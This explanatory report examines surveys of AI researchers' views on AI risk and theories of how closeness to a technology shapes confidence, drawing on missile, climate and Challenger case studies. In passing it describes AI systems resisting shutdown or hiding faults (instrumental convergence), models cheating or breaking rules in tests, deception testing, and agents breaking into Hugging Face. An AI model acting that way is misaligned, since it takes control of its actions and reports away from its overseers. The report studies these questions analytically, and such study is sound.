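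Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in the survey, told Scientific American that some questions required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that can outperform people at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. Almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming headline. He thought the survey should have encouraged careful analysis of each risk instead of focusing on how much to worry, and he doubted that most respondents had done any such analysis. Katja Grace, the lead researcher, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include that question.

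Dietterich's point about the assumption applies to a question about the long-run effects of such machines, for which the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%. The three questions in the table do not include the assumption, and their medians are no lower, so the assumption can't explain the headline result, though it may have influenced some respondents who saw it earlier in the survey. His doubt about the quality of the reasoning is harder to answer, and Grace and colleagues themselves warn that the respondents are experts in AI research rather than in forecasting.

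Other researchers objected to the survey's questions and its sample. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered the survey and later regretted it, because it asked about extinction without saying how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that the team had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply because they get less email. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes. The missing conferences could matter, though, since people who study AI's present harms may think differently about future ones.

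People can also use probabilities to mean different things. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die whose sides are not all known. A player knows that one side has a star and that three others might have one. The player could reasonably say one in six when asked how confident they are that a star will come up, but might say four in six when asked whether one could. Researchers estimating AI risk know much less than this player does, so some who answer "5%" may mean that they expect the outcome about one time in twenty, and others that they can't rule it out.

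Researchers who answered 5% may even think the risk is close to zero. In one experiment that Grace and colleagues describe, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts replies that a researcher whose guess was one in a million would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%, and that respondents who had thought most about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers. These are good reasons to doubt that the typical researcher considers the risk negligible, but they don't make 5% a precise estimate.

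Other surveys suggest that at least a substantial minority of researchers takes the possibility of catastrophe seriously. The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys, although a 2019 survey by a different team found 2%. In a 2022 survey of 327 language-technology researchers, which Grace and colleagues also cite, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

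### What most researchers worry about

The UCL survey gives the fuller account of researchers' everyday concerns. The team invited 99,516 people, drawn at random from a list of 165,226 authors. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who began the survey. Of these, 5,318 finished, and the team analysed the 4,260 who had also ticked the consent box. These respondents worked in 92 countries, and three quarters said their jobs mostly involved AI.

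AI Impacts considers this method weaker than its own. It objects that the UCL team excluded a fifth of the completed surveys and reported no attempt to reduce or measure bias from people not replying. The UCL team also offered no payment, and acknowledges that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. These problems make the exact percentages less reliable, but they are unlikely to have made a common worry about extinction look rare.

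No single worry dominated the answers, and the most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Some worries were more specific to people in the field, including the public's poor understanding of AI (5.4%) and hype (5.1%). Nearly a quarter of answers concerned what people do with AI after its release, whether out of malice, carelessness or too much trust. Karanam notes that few respondents described a particular misuse or said who would be responsible for it, so "misuse" may cover quite different fears.

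Researchers were much more positive about AI than the British public was. In the UCL team's survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or equalled its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics, the public's figures were 57% and 28%. But when the two groups chose from a list of possible harms, they picked the same top three: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime.

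Researchers focused on misuse, but they also criticized how companies develop AI. Two thirds held the makers of AI systems responsible for what those systems do. Only a quarter thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images, and most thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology and that the debate about extinction gives a misleading impression of the field. The first conclusion seems right for most respondents, but the second is less certain because the survey had no question about how likely extinction is.

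### Hope and fear in the same person

The UCL team also asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, is inevitable, but did not define the term for respondents. About 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who did not to worry about the gravest risks (5% compared with 1%) and less likely to worry about hype (2% compared with 10%). The paper labels the gravest risks "existential risk/alignment", but the percentages seem too low to cover both.

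People who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. This would make sense if researchers disagree first about how powerful AI will become. A researcher who thinks AI will remain a useful statistical tool has little reason to expect it to end disease or humanity, while one who expects it to surpass people at everything has reason to take both possibilities seriously. The pattern would be harder to explain if researchers simply ranged from optimists to pessimists, because those with more fear should then have less enthusiasm.

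Other surveys support this reading. Almost two thirds of Grace and colleagues' respondents saw some chance of both extremely good and extremely bad long-run outcomes. Even among those who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48% put the chance of something as bad as extinction at 5% or more.

Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public, and used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into types by the pattern of their answers. O'Donovan and colleagues report the results:

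| Type | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent: sees high risks and high benefits | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists expected AI to do a great deal of both good and harm. Members of the public were only about half as likely to expect both. The boundaries between groups depend partly on the analysts' choices, and only 8% of the scientists contacted took part, so the exact shares matter less than the overall pattern. This group's ambivalence may help explain why many AI experts are enthusiastic about AI but want firmer regulation of it.

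### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field tried to identify the beliefs behind the disagreement. Field first used the language model Claude to extract the main objections to AI safety concerns from 42 interviews with experts, then turned the nine most common into statements. About 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference, received the survey, and 111 answered, a response rate of 10%. They rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some of the average ratings were:

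| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

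Experts' beliefs tended to fall into two clusters. Those who thought future AIs would be tools without goals also tended to think that people could simply switch them off and that others exaggerated the risk. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. In the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view, advanced systems will try to preserve themselves, and researchers should worry about catastrophe. People who held the first view generally wanted AGI sooner.

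The two views lead to different conclusions from the same facts, for example about whether people could turn off a dangerous system. If AI is a tool, a dangerous system is like a faulty machine, and an operator who notices the fault can cut the power. If AI is an agent pursuing a goal, it can't achieve that goal once it is turned off, so it has a reason to hide the fault or prevent the shutdown. This is an example of what safety researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that an intelligent system with almost any goal would find it useful to stay in operation and gain control of resources.

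The clusters are a better guide to which beliefs go together than to what individual experts think. In the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements, assuming that everyone rated both. They may have thought that the risk was real but that some people exaggerated it. The survey therefore provides little evidence that the field consists of two hostile camps.

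Safety researchers were also more confident than other researchers that current methods could lead to AGI. Only 27% of the whole sample agreed. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a separate survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Many researchers may have been relaxed about advanced AI because they didn't expect it soon. They gave these answers before the advances of 2026, so some have probably changed their minds.

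### Whether sceptics know less

Field's most debatable finding is that respondents who knew fewer AI safety terms were less concerned about AI risk. Respondents rated their own familiarity with terms from machine learning and AI safety. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. (Another 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, which the abstract misreports as the share who had heard of it.) Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of other respondents. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

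Familiarity with instrumental convergence was only weakly correlated (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the differences in the other. Some 29% of people who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well thought that future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of those who didn't. But the subgroups were small, with only about 23 people in the first, so two or three different answers would have closed the gap.

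The way Field recruited safety researchers could also have produced a link between knowing safety terms and worrying about the risk where none existed. Most came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study, and such people both know the terms and worry about the risk. Suppose, for example, that 90 ordinary researchers take part, of whom 20 know the terms and 70 don't, and that half of each group thinks the risk is overstated. Now add 10 safety researchers who all know the terms and all disagree that the risk is overstated. Of the 30 people who now know the terms, 10 think the risk is overstated, or 33%, which is 17 points lower than the 50% among those who don't know them.

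Only seven safety researchers seem to have rated the statements in Field's survey. The safety group made up 9% of respondents, and every average in its column of the table is a multiple of one-seventh. A fairer test would leave this group out and check whether the link still held among the other respondents.

Even if familiarity with AI safety terms went along with worry about AI, the worry could have come first, since a researcher who is already worried will probably read more about AI safety and learn its terms. Field also relied on people's own reports of their familiarity and didn't test whether they could explain the ideas. Someone might claim to know a term after seeing it in an online argument, while a sceptic who had thought carefully about runaway machines might not recognise the term safety researchers use.

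Field ran one experiment that could separate cause from effect. Respondents rated the statements before and after reading a short, randomly chosen text. Three of the texts were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people remained at that stage, so each text had about 22 readers, and none spent more than a few minutes reading. The experiment therefore shows that a short passage doesn't convert many experts, but it provides little evidence about the effect of months of study.

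Sceptics can also attribute the other side's views to ignorance. The safety researchers in the sample were slightly less familiar with some technical terms in machine learning, so a critic could say that people fear AI because they don't know how it works. Many AI researchers seem to think this about the public. When Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future AI came from misunderstanding AI research, 55% of respondents said to a large extent or almost entirely. Neither explanation does much to settle who is right, because a badly informed person can still hold a correct opinion.

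### The influence of colleagues

People learn about AI risk from other people, so it is hard to separate what researchers have read from whom they know. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines AI safety as a community with its own ways of producing knowledge. O'Donovan and colleagues cite it to support their claim that the field has prioritized existential and speculative risks over more immediate harms that affect some people more than others.

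Belonging to such a community could make someone more worried than the evidence justifies. Members read the same essays, apply to the same funders and may hesitate to tell friends that their life's work is unnecessary. Other communities influence their members too. The UCL team works in the social study of science, where many scholars distrust predictions about technology and pay close attention to power and inequality. An academic who builds image-recognition systems may find it awkward to tell colleagues that their field could kill everyone. Social influence explains why opinions cluster, but not which cluster is mistaken.

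### What sceptics and worriers dispute

If ignorance or poor communication caused most of the disagreement, a long and careful conversation should reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and by video call, and made forecasts. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the typical concerned participant spent 31.

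At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worrier gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. By then the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining disagreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier tournament, where four months of discussion changed few minds.

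This is better evidence than Field's experiment against the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments. But it applies imperfectly to AI researchers, because nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and only two were experts in a relevant field. The institute recruited the worried participants through the effective altruism movement and through staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. It chose both groups because they disagreed strongly, so the size of each group doesn't show how common either view is.

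The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. Suppose a worrier puts the risk at 25% and a sceptic at 1%, a gap of 24 points, and they consider whether AI will be able to evade shutdown by 2030. The worrier thinks this is 80% likely, and would raise their risk estimate to 28% if it happened and lower it to 13% if it didn't. The sceptic thinks it is 10% likely, and would move to 5.5% if it happened and 0.5% if it didn't. The gap would shrink to 22.5 points if it happened and 12.5 if it didn't, because either outcome would surprise one of them. If they had agreed on the probability, the answer could not have narrowed the gap on average.

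One of the best cruxes they found was similar: whether an independent evaluator would conclude before 2030 that AI systems could operate on their own and resist being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, in expectation, narrow a 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points. Most of the disagreement evidently wasn't about anything either side expected to see by 2030. More recent forecasts fit this finding. In spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. People can therefore expect rapid progress and still doubt that it will end in catastrophe.

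The groups differed more over what would happen later. They disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very capable AI, and how well society would respond. Experts also differ widely over AI's slower and more ordinary effects. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that a panel of experts forecast AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, and the top quarter said 50% and the bottom quarter 10%.

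These forecasts rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes the extinction of a species of eight billion within decades seem very unlikely. The worriers started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. The worriers were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for prediction, since an error at any step can ruin the conclusion.

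Neither starting point is unreasonable, and no experiment can easily decide between them. Expecting slow change works well for most forecasts, but it would have missed the few events that brought radical change. The comparison with extinct mammals assumes that AI will resemble a rival species more than a machine, and Field's two clusters of beliefs differ on this point.

The groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a collapse in population or very low human well-being. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause one of these disasters, and the median worrier gave 40%. Both groups therefore thought that AI could eventually do enormous damage, and much of their dispute about extinction by 2100 was about how soon that damage would come and how severe it would be.

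One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether people like them would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is more likely because participants would see a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of important new evidence, though it could also be conformity. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the project as a study of the limits of adversarial collaboration.

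Expectations about regulation also affected the forecasts. Six worriers lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them cited the greater attention that politicians and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Sceptics who gave low estimates were not necessarily indifferent to the risk. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them wrote. Another argued that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance that most of humanity would die as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high. People with very different forecasts could therefore support some of the same precautions.

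In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, up from 49% in 2016. They agreed much less about which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic: 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster.

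## How working close to a technology affects confidence and concern

Some AI researchers work much more closely with the most powerful systems than others do, which might explain some of their disagreement. Scholars who studied missiles, physics, climate models and the space shuttle have proposed several accounts of how closeness affects judgement. Some imply that the people who build a technology will doubt it more than others do, and some imply the opposite.

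Most of these accounts are about confidence in a technology, which is different from concern about its dangers. An engineer who doubts that a language model works as advertised may worry more about hospitals relying on it, but less about the model escaping human control. So even a well-supported theory about who doubts a technology doesn't directly predict who will be afraid of it.

### The certainty trough

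The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), traced the development of guidance systems for nuclear missiles. A ballistic missile with inertial guidance works out its position using only its own measurements of acceleration. Accuracy mattered because only a very accurate missile could destroy an enemy missile in its silo. But nobody could test it under the conditions of a real attack. American test flights typically crossed the Pacific from California, whereas in a war the missiles would have flown over the Arctic, so people had to judge whether the test results would apply in a war.

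The certainty trough is the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the making of a technology. For missile accuracy, uncertainty is fairly high among the engineers who design and test guidance systems and know how many assumptions lie behind an accuracy figure. It is lowest among people who are committed to the missile programme but only use the figures, such as officials who make plans based on them. It is highest among people who distrust the whole institution or prefer a rival technology, such as supporters of the manned bomber.

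*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) presents the curve as a correction to the common expectation that the people closest to a technology trust it most and that ignorant people fear it. The curve sketches a pattern found in several studies, so it has no units and can't predict how large any difference will be.

If the trough applies to AI, researchers who train and test models should doubt claims about them more than the investors, sales staff and corporate buyers who rely on those claims. Technology enthusiasts in MITRE's 2022 survey trusted AI's safety more than the public did, which fits part of the curve. But MITRE did not report separate results for people who build AI, so the survey can't show whether they are more doubtful than the enthusiasts.

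### Distance lends enchantment

The sociologist Harry Collins drew a similar idea from his studies of physicists. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) use the term "core-set" for the scientists whose own experiments or theories bear directly on a dispute, often only about a dozen people. Members of the core-set keep hearing each other's objections, so they become certain more slowly than scientists just outside it. Collins and Evans sum up this effect as "distance lends enchantment".

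One reason they give is that outsiders learn about the dispute from journals, colleagues and the media, which condense and simplify it. The other is that outsiders often have to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to fund research into cold fusion, and small uncertainties don't help them make it. Their decision can then make it harder for the scientists in the core-set to maintain their remaining doubts. For example, researchers in an AI lab might argue for months over whether a test for deception really detects it, while a minister who has read a one-page summary has to decide whether the company can release the model.

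Collins's idea is that distance from scientific work strengthens both favourable and unfavourable opinions of it, although his word "enchantment" suggests only the favourable ones. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), he says that the further people are from the work, the more decisively perfect "or wrong" it looks. This is compatible with MacKenzie's curve, on which opponents are the most uncertain, because people can be confident in their doubts about a technology. A bomber enthusiast, for example, may be sure that missiles will miss.

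Collins and Evans also write that the public loses confidence in specialists when it sees a scientific dispute before the core-set has settled it. People expect the agreement they know from older science, but they find specialists arguing and changing their minds. This seems a fair description of the public debate about AI risk.

They argue that scientists should count as ordinary citizens, with no special authority, on technical questions outside their own specialism, which is also awkward for surveys of AI researchers. The core-set on whether a large language model would resist being shut down might be a few dozen people who run the relevant experiments. Someone who builds systems to read X-rays would be outside it, but would count as an AI expert in every survey.

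### Climate modellers who grew attached to their models

Both accounts assume that makers know the weaknesses of their own work. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen challenged this in a 2005 study of general circulation models, the computer programs that scientists use to project how greenhouse gases will change the climate. She interviewed and observed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who worked with them, and found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to see their models' flaws. Some had grown attached to models they had devoted much of their careers to.

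Lahsen also found it hard to place people on MacKenzie's curve. Climate scientists at many sites contribute to a model, and someone who produces one part uses the others. Similarly, one team may prepare a frontier AI model's training text, another may run the reinforcement learning and a third may test for dangerous behaviour, and each depends on results that it did not produce. An engineer on the first team may be as far from the safety tests as a well-informed journalist. It therefore makes more sense to measure a person's distance from a particular claim than from "AI" as a whole.

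Lahsen's findings suggest that the best judge of an AI system may be someone who knows it well but did not build it, such as an outside tester with full access. She found that modellers sometimes missed faults, which doesn't show that makers are usually overconfident. They could still be the best judges most of the time.

### The space shuttle and the normalisation of deviance

Repeated exposure to a problem can also make people less alarmed by it. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. It broke apart because the O-rings failed. These were rubber seals meant to keep hot gas from escaping between the segments of the booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below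 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident because it looked like managers had knowingly broken the rules. She found in NASA's records that the agency had a clear procedure for making decisions and followed it consistently. Engineers could not observe the O-rings in flight, so they examined them after each mission, worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it. As the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA came to regard the O-ring damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard the normalisation of deviance.

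Each step that led to the Challenger disaster seemed reasonable to the people who took it. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* explains that a second O-ring had contained the gas each time the first was damaged, so NASA waived its requirements instead of stopping flights to redesign the joint. In the ASA Culture Section's *Four Questions for Diane Vaughan* (2018), Vaughan attributes the mistake partly to pressure to keep flying and partly to the professional culture engineers had absorbed in their training.

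The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, put more of the blame on managers. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers estimated the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers estimated it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

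The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions, and two ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew. The chance of two or more losses would have been about 39% if the risk on every flight had been 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it had been 1 in 100,000.

NASA's record before the accident did little to show which figure was right. All 24 earlier missions had returned, but a shuttle with a 1-in-100 risk of loss on each flight would complete 24 flights safely 79% of the time, and one with a 1-in-100,000 risk would do so almost every time. Someone who initially considered the two figures equally likely should therefore have given the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 a probability of only about 56% after those missions.

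The damaged O-rings were more informative than the safe landings. The worst damage on an earlier flight had reached a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and officials called this a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. The designers had not meant the beam to crack at all, so the crack showed that the design had failed, even though the bridge still stood.

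He found that the rules for the shuttle's main engines had loosened in the same way. NASA originally wanted two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as it would let any engine run in use. It later applied the rule to separate parts instead of whole engines. Then it let some turbine blades run for as long as the sample that had cracked earliest, which removed the margin. Finally, some argued that a cracked blade was not a failure unless it broke, a definition under which no engine had ever failed.

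### Where the shuttle evidence fits the theories

The shuttle only partly fits the certainty trough. As the trough predicts, the engineers who made it had doubts, and the managers who relied on their work had few. But Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that a main engine would fail. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, put it at 1 in 10,000. NASA's own engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center put it at 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who advised NASA put it at 1 or 2 in 100. The people closest to the engine were therefore the most confident, and the outsider was the least. This looks more like Lahsen's climate modellers, or like a company defending its product.

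Hindsight may also have affected the engineers' estimates, since Feynman gathered at least some of them in interviews after the accident. NASA's optimism was on record before the accident, in a February 1985 document that described the probability of a successful mission as "necessarily very close to 1.0".

Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes Vaughan's conclusion that "engineers and managers together" had found a way to carry on as if nothing was wrong. She did not think that the engineers had seen the danger while the managers ignored it. She and Feynman may both be right. An engineer could believe the risk was 1 in 100 and still approve each flight, because the damage looked no worse than last time and approval was the normal outcome.

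In an AI lab, normalisation would work in much the same way. Researchers see a model cheat or break rules in tests. They fix the behaviour they have found and release the model. If nothing terrible follows, the next such incident seems more ordinary. If this happens, staff who have been through many releases would be calmer than new colleagues who have seen the same test results, and the lab's standards for release would loosen through small, well-argued changes. Outsiders could check for this loosening by comparing successive versions of the lab's safety framework.

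An accident can interrupt the process. Altman was alarmed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, but the shuttle's history suggests that such alarm may not last. In 2003, foam insulation struck the wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch, and the damage destroyed the vehicle on its return. Columbia Magazine reports that a woman in tears later told Vaughan at a NASA lunch, "I can't believe we did this again."

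### Dread, familiarity and the psychology of risk

The psychologist Paul Slovic offers a different reason to expect insiders to be calmer. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he describes a study in which several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, and the League's members ranked them 22nd.

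The experts' judgements of risk closely followed the number of deaths each activity caused per year. Lay people could also estimate deaths reasonably well when asked, but their judgements of risk depended more on other features of the hazard. They gave high ratings to hazards they dreaded, meaning those that seemed uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. They also tended to be more concerned about hazards that were new, hard to observe or slow to take effect.

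Advanced AI has nearly all of these features for the public but fewer for the people who build it. Developers have chosen to work with AI, use it every day and have at least some control over it. Slovic's work therefore predicts that they will see less risk than the public does. O'Donovan and colleagues cite studies of nanotechnology and synthetic biology that fit this pattern, in which the public saw higher risks and lower benefits than scientists did.

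The comparison with AI is weaker for catastrophic risks. Slovic's experts could base their rankings on records of deaths, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, so AI researchers must rely on judgement and theory like everyone else. His expert group also had only 15 people, who specialised in assessing risk rather than building the technologies. They differed from the public more in their knowledge of death rates than in how closely they worked with nuclear reactors.

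A later study, *Intuitive Toxicology* by Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Slovic (1992), is more relevant to the effect of working in an industry. It found that toxicologists employed by industry tended to judge chemicals safer than toxicologists in universities and government did, though the groups had broadly similar expertise. But the study can't show whether working in industry reassured the industry toxicologists or whether people who were already less worried about chemicals were more willing to work there.

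### Whether the UCL survey measures distance

O'Donovan and colleagues say that their 2024 survey supports the hypothesis that distance lends enchantment in AI, because there is "more uncertainty among the researchers who are closest to the technology". The survey does show that researchers' opinions vary more than the public debate suggests. But it didn't directly measure distance or uncertainty, so it can't test the hypothesis.

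The team asked how much each person's job involved AI, which could have served as a rough measure of how close they were to the technology. A large majority answered "mostly", 20% "somewhat" and about 5% "slightly", so the groups were large enough to compare. But the published comparisons divide respondents by gender, sector, optimism, views of the public and belief that human-level AI is inevitable, not by how much they work with AI.

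Variety of opinion is also different from uncertainty. Suppose ten researchers consider whether AI will cause mass unemployment. If five are sure that it will and five are sure that it won't, they disagree sharply, but none of them is uncertain. If all ten say the chance is 50%, they agree completely, but all of them are uncertain. The survey's main evidence, the wide range of answers about what worried researchers most, doesn't distinguish between these cases.

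When asked what material AI companies should be allowed to use for training, 5% of the researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the British public in a separate survey. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis about uncertainty. Many members of the public may have answered "don't know" because they had never thought about the question, rather than because they had considered the evidence and found it inconclusive.

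A proper test would also need people one step removed from the research, such as investors, sales staff and corporate buyers, whom the survey did not include as a separate group. O'Donovan and colleagues contrast their respondents with the few technology leaders and prominent scientists who dominate public debate, but many of those people are close to the technology themselves.

The survey's comparison of firms and universities comes closer to testing the effects of working in the industry. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were about as likely as other researchers to say that most people do not understand those risks and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. Similar shares of industry researchers (43%) and academics (47%) thought that companies should need explicit permission from creators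 to train AI on their work.

When asked for their greatest worry, 7% of researchers in firms named hype, compared with 4% of those in universities. Another 9% in firms named jobs, compared with 7% in universities, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Almost nobody in firms named the environment, compared with 2% in universities.

The result on hype could mean that people in firms know better than others how far AI products fall short of the claims made for them, as the certainty trough would predict. But O'Donovan and colleagues also counted complaints about exaggerated fear as concerns about hype. One respondent in that category objected that people "overhype it or else see it as an evil". Such a person's concern about hype may be the opinion that the public worries too much.

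Whether researchers work in industry or at a university is a poor measure of how closely they work with AI, since an industry researcher may be a retailer's analyst who only uses it to predict sales. It is a better measure of who pays them. Private-sector experts in Pew's survey trusted AI companies more than university experts did, which could reflect financial interest, loyalty, better information or the kind of person who takes a company job.

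People who work similarly close to a technology can differ just as much. In the UCL survey, 8% of women named bias as their greatest worry, compared with 4% of men. O'Donovan and colleagues had expected something like this because feminist sociology argues that people's social position affects which problems they notice. Since 81% of respondents were men, a change in who entered the field could change its average opinion even if nobody changed their mind.

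### How hiring and resignations can imitate a change of mind

Selection can create large differences of opinion between labs even if working in a lab doesn't change anyone's views. Suppose two labs each hire 300 people. Northgate is known for its safety research, so researchers who are worried about AI are keen to join it. Southgate is known for moving fast and attracts mostly people who aren't worried. Over the next three years, Northgate loses a tenth of both its worried and unworried staff. Southgate also loses a tenth of its unworried staff, but six in ten of its worried staff leave because they dislike how the lab is run.

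| | Northgate | Southgate |
|---|---|---|
| Worried staff hired | 200 | 50 |
| Unworried staff hired | 100 | 250 |
| Share worried at the start | 67% | 17% |
| Worried staff after three years | 180 | 20 |
| Unworried staff after three years | 90 | 225 |
| Share worried after three years | 67% | 8% |

Nobody at either lab changed their mind, but after three years staff at Northgate would be about eight times as likely to be worried as staff at Southgate. The share of worried staff at Southgate would also have fallen by half, so someone who had surveyed that lab twice might wrongly conclude that working with AI had reassured its staff.

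Selection can also hide a real change. Suppose that Southgate's work instead convinces 40 of its 250 unworried employees that AI is dangerous, bringing the number of worried employees to 90, and that half of those 90 then resign. Of the remaining employees, 45 are worried and 210 are not, so 18% are worried, almost the same as at the start. In a survey, the work would appear to have had no effect, although it changed the minds of about one in six of the employees who began unworried.

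The same problem affects comparisons between whole professions. The surveys find that people who work in AI are both more impressed by it and more comfortable with it than the public. That difference could exist even if the work itself had no effect on them, because people who dread AI or expect little of it tend to stay out of the field.

### What would separate cause from selection

A study of lab employees could separate the job's effect on their opinions from the effect of who joins and leaves only if it surveyed them before they started work and continued after they left. Hiring can't explain a change in one person's opinions, and following people who leave would keep resignations from distorting the average. The study would also need a comparison group, because events such as a new model or a security breach can change everyone's opinions at once. People who turned down an offer from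 the same lab would be a reasonable choice, though an imperfect one, since they may have refused because of their opinions about AI.

A survey would have to measure confidence and concern separately. Researchers could ask respondents to estimate the probability that a particular safety test would catch a dangerous model, then ask how sure they are of that estimate and how worried they are. The certainty trough predicts that new technical staff will become less sure of the test as they learn how it works. Normalisation predicts that they will worry less after each release that goes well. Lahsen's findings suggest that people who designed the test will be slower than others to notice its faults.

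Existing repeated surveys can't replace such a study. AI Impacts reports results for the field as a whole, not for individuals as they join and leave labs. The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same panel each time, but few of its members work at frontier labs, and the surveys began after they had joined those labs.

Accounts by people who left labs are the nearest substitute, and they describe different histories. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. He had worked closely with the technology for decades before changing his mind, so recent progress probably mattered more than closeness, and outsiders could see much of that progress.

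Daniel Kokotajlo's history looks more like selection, because he was already worried about where rapid AI progress might lead before he joined OpenAI. He had published a detailed forecast of that progress in 2021. He left in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. Jacob Coxon also criticised the labs when he left Anthropic, but a resignation statement is poor evidence of what someone believed when they were hired.

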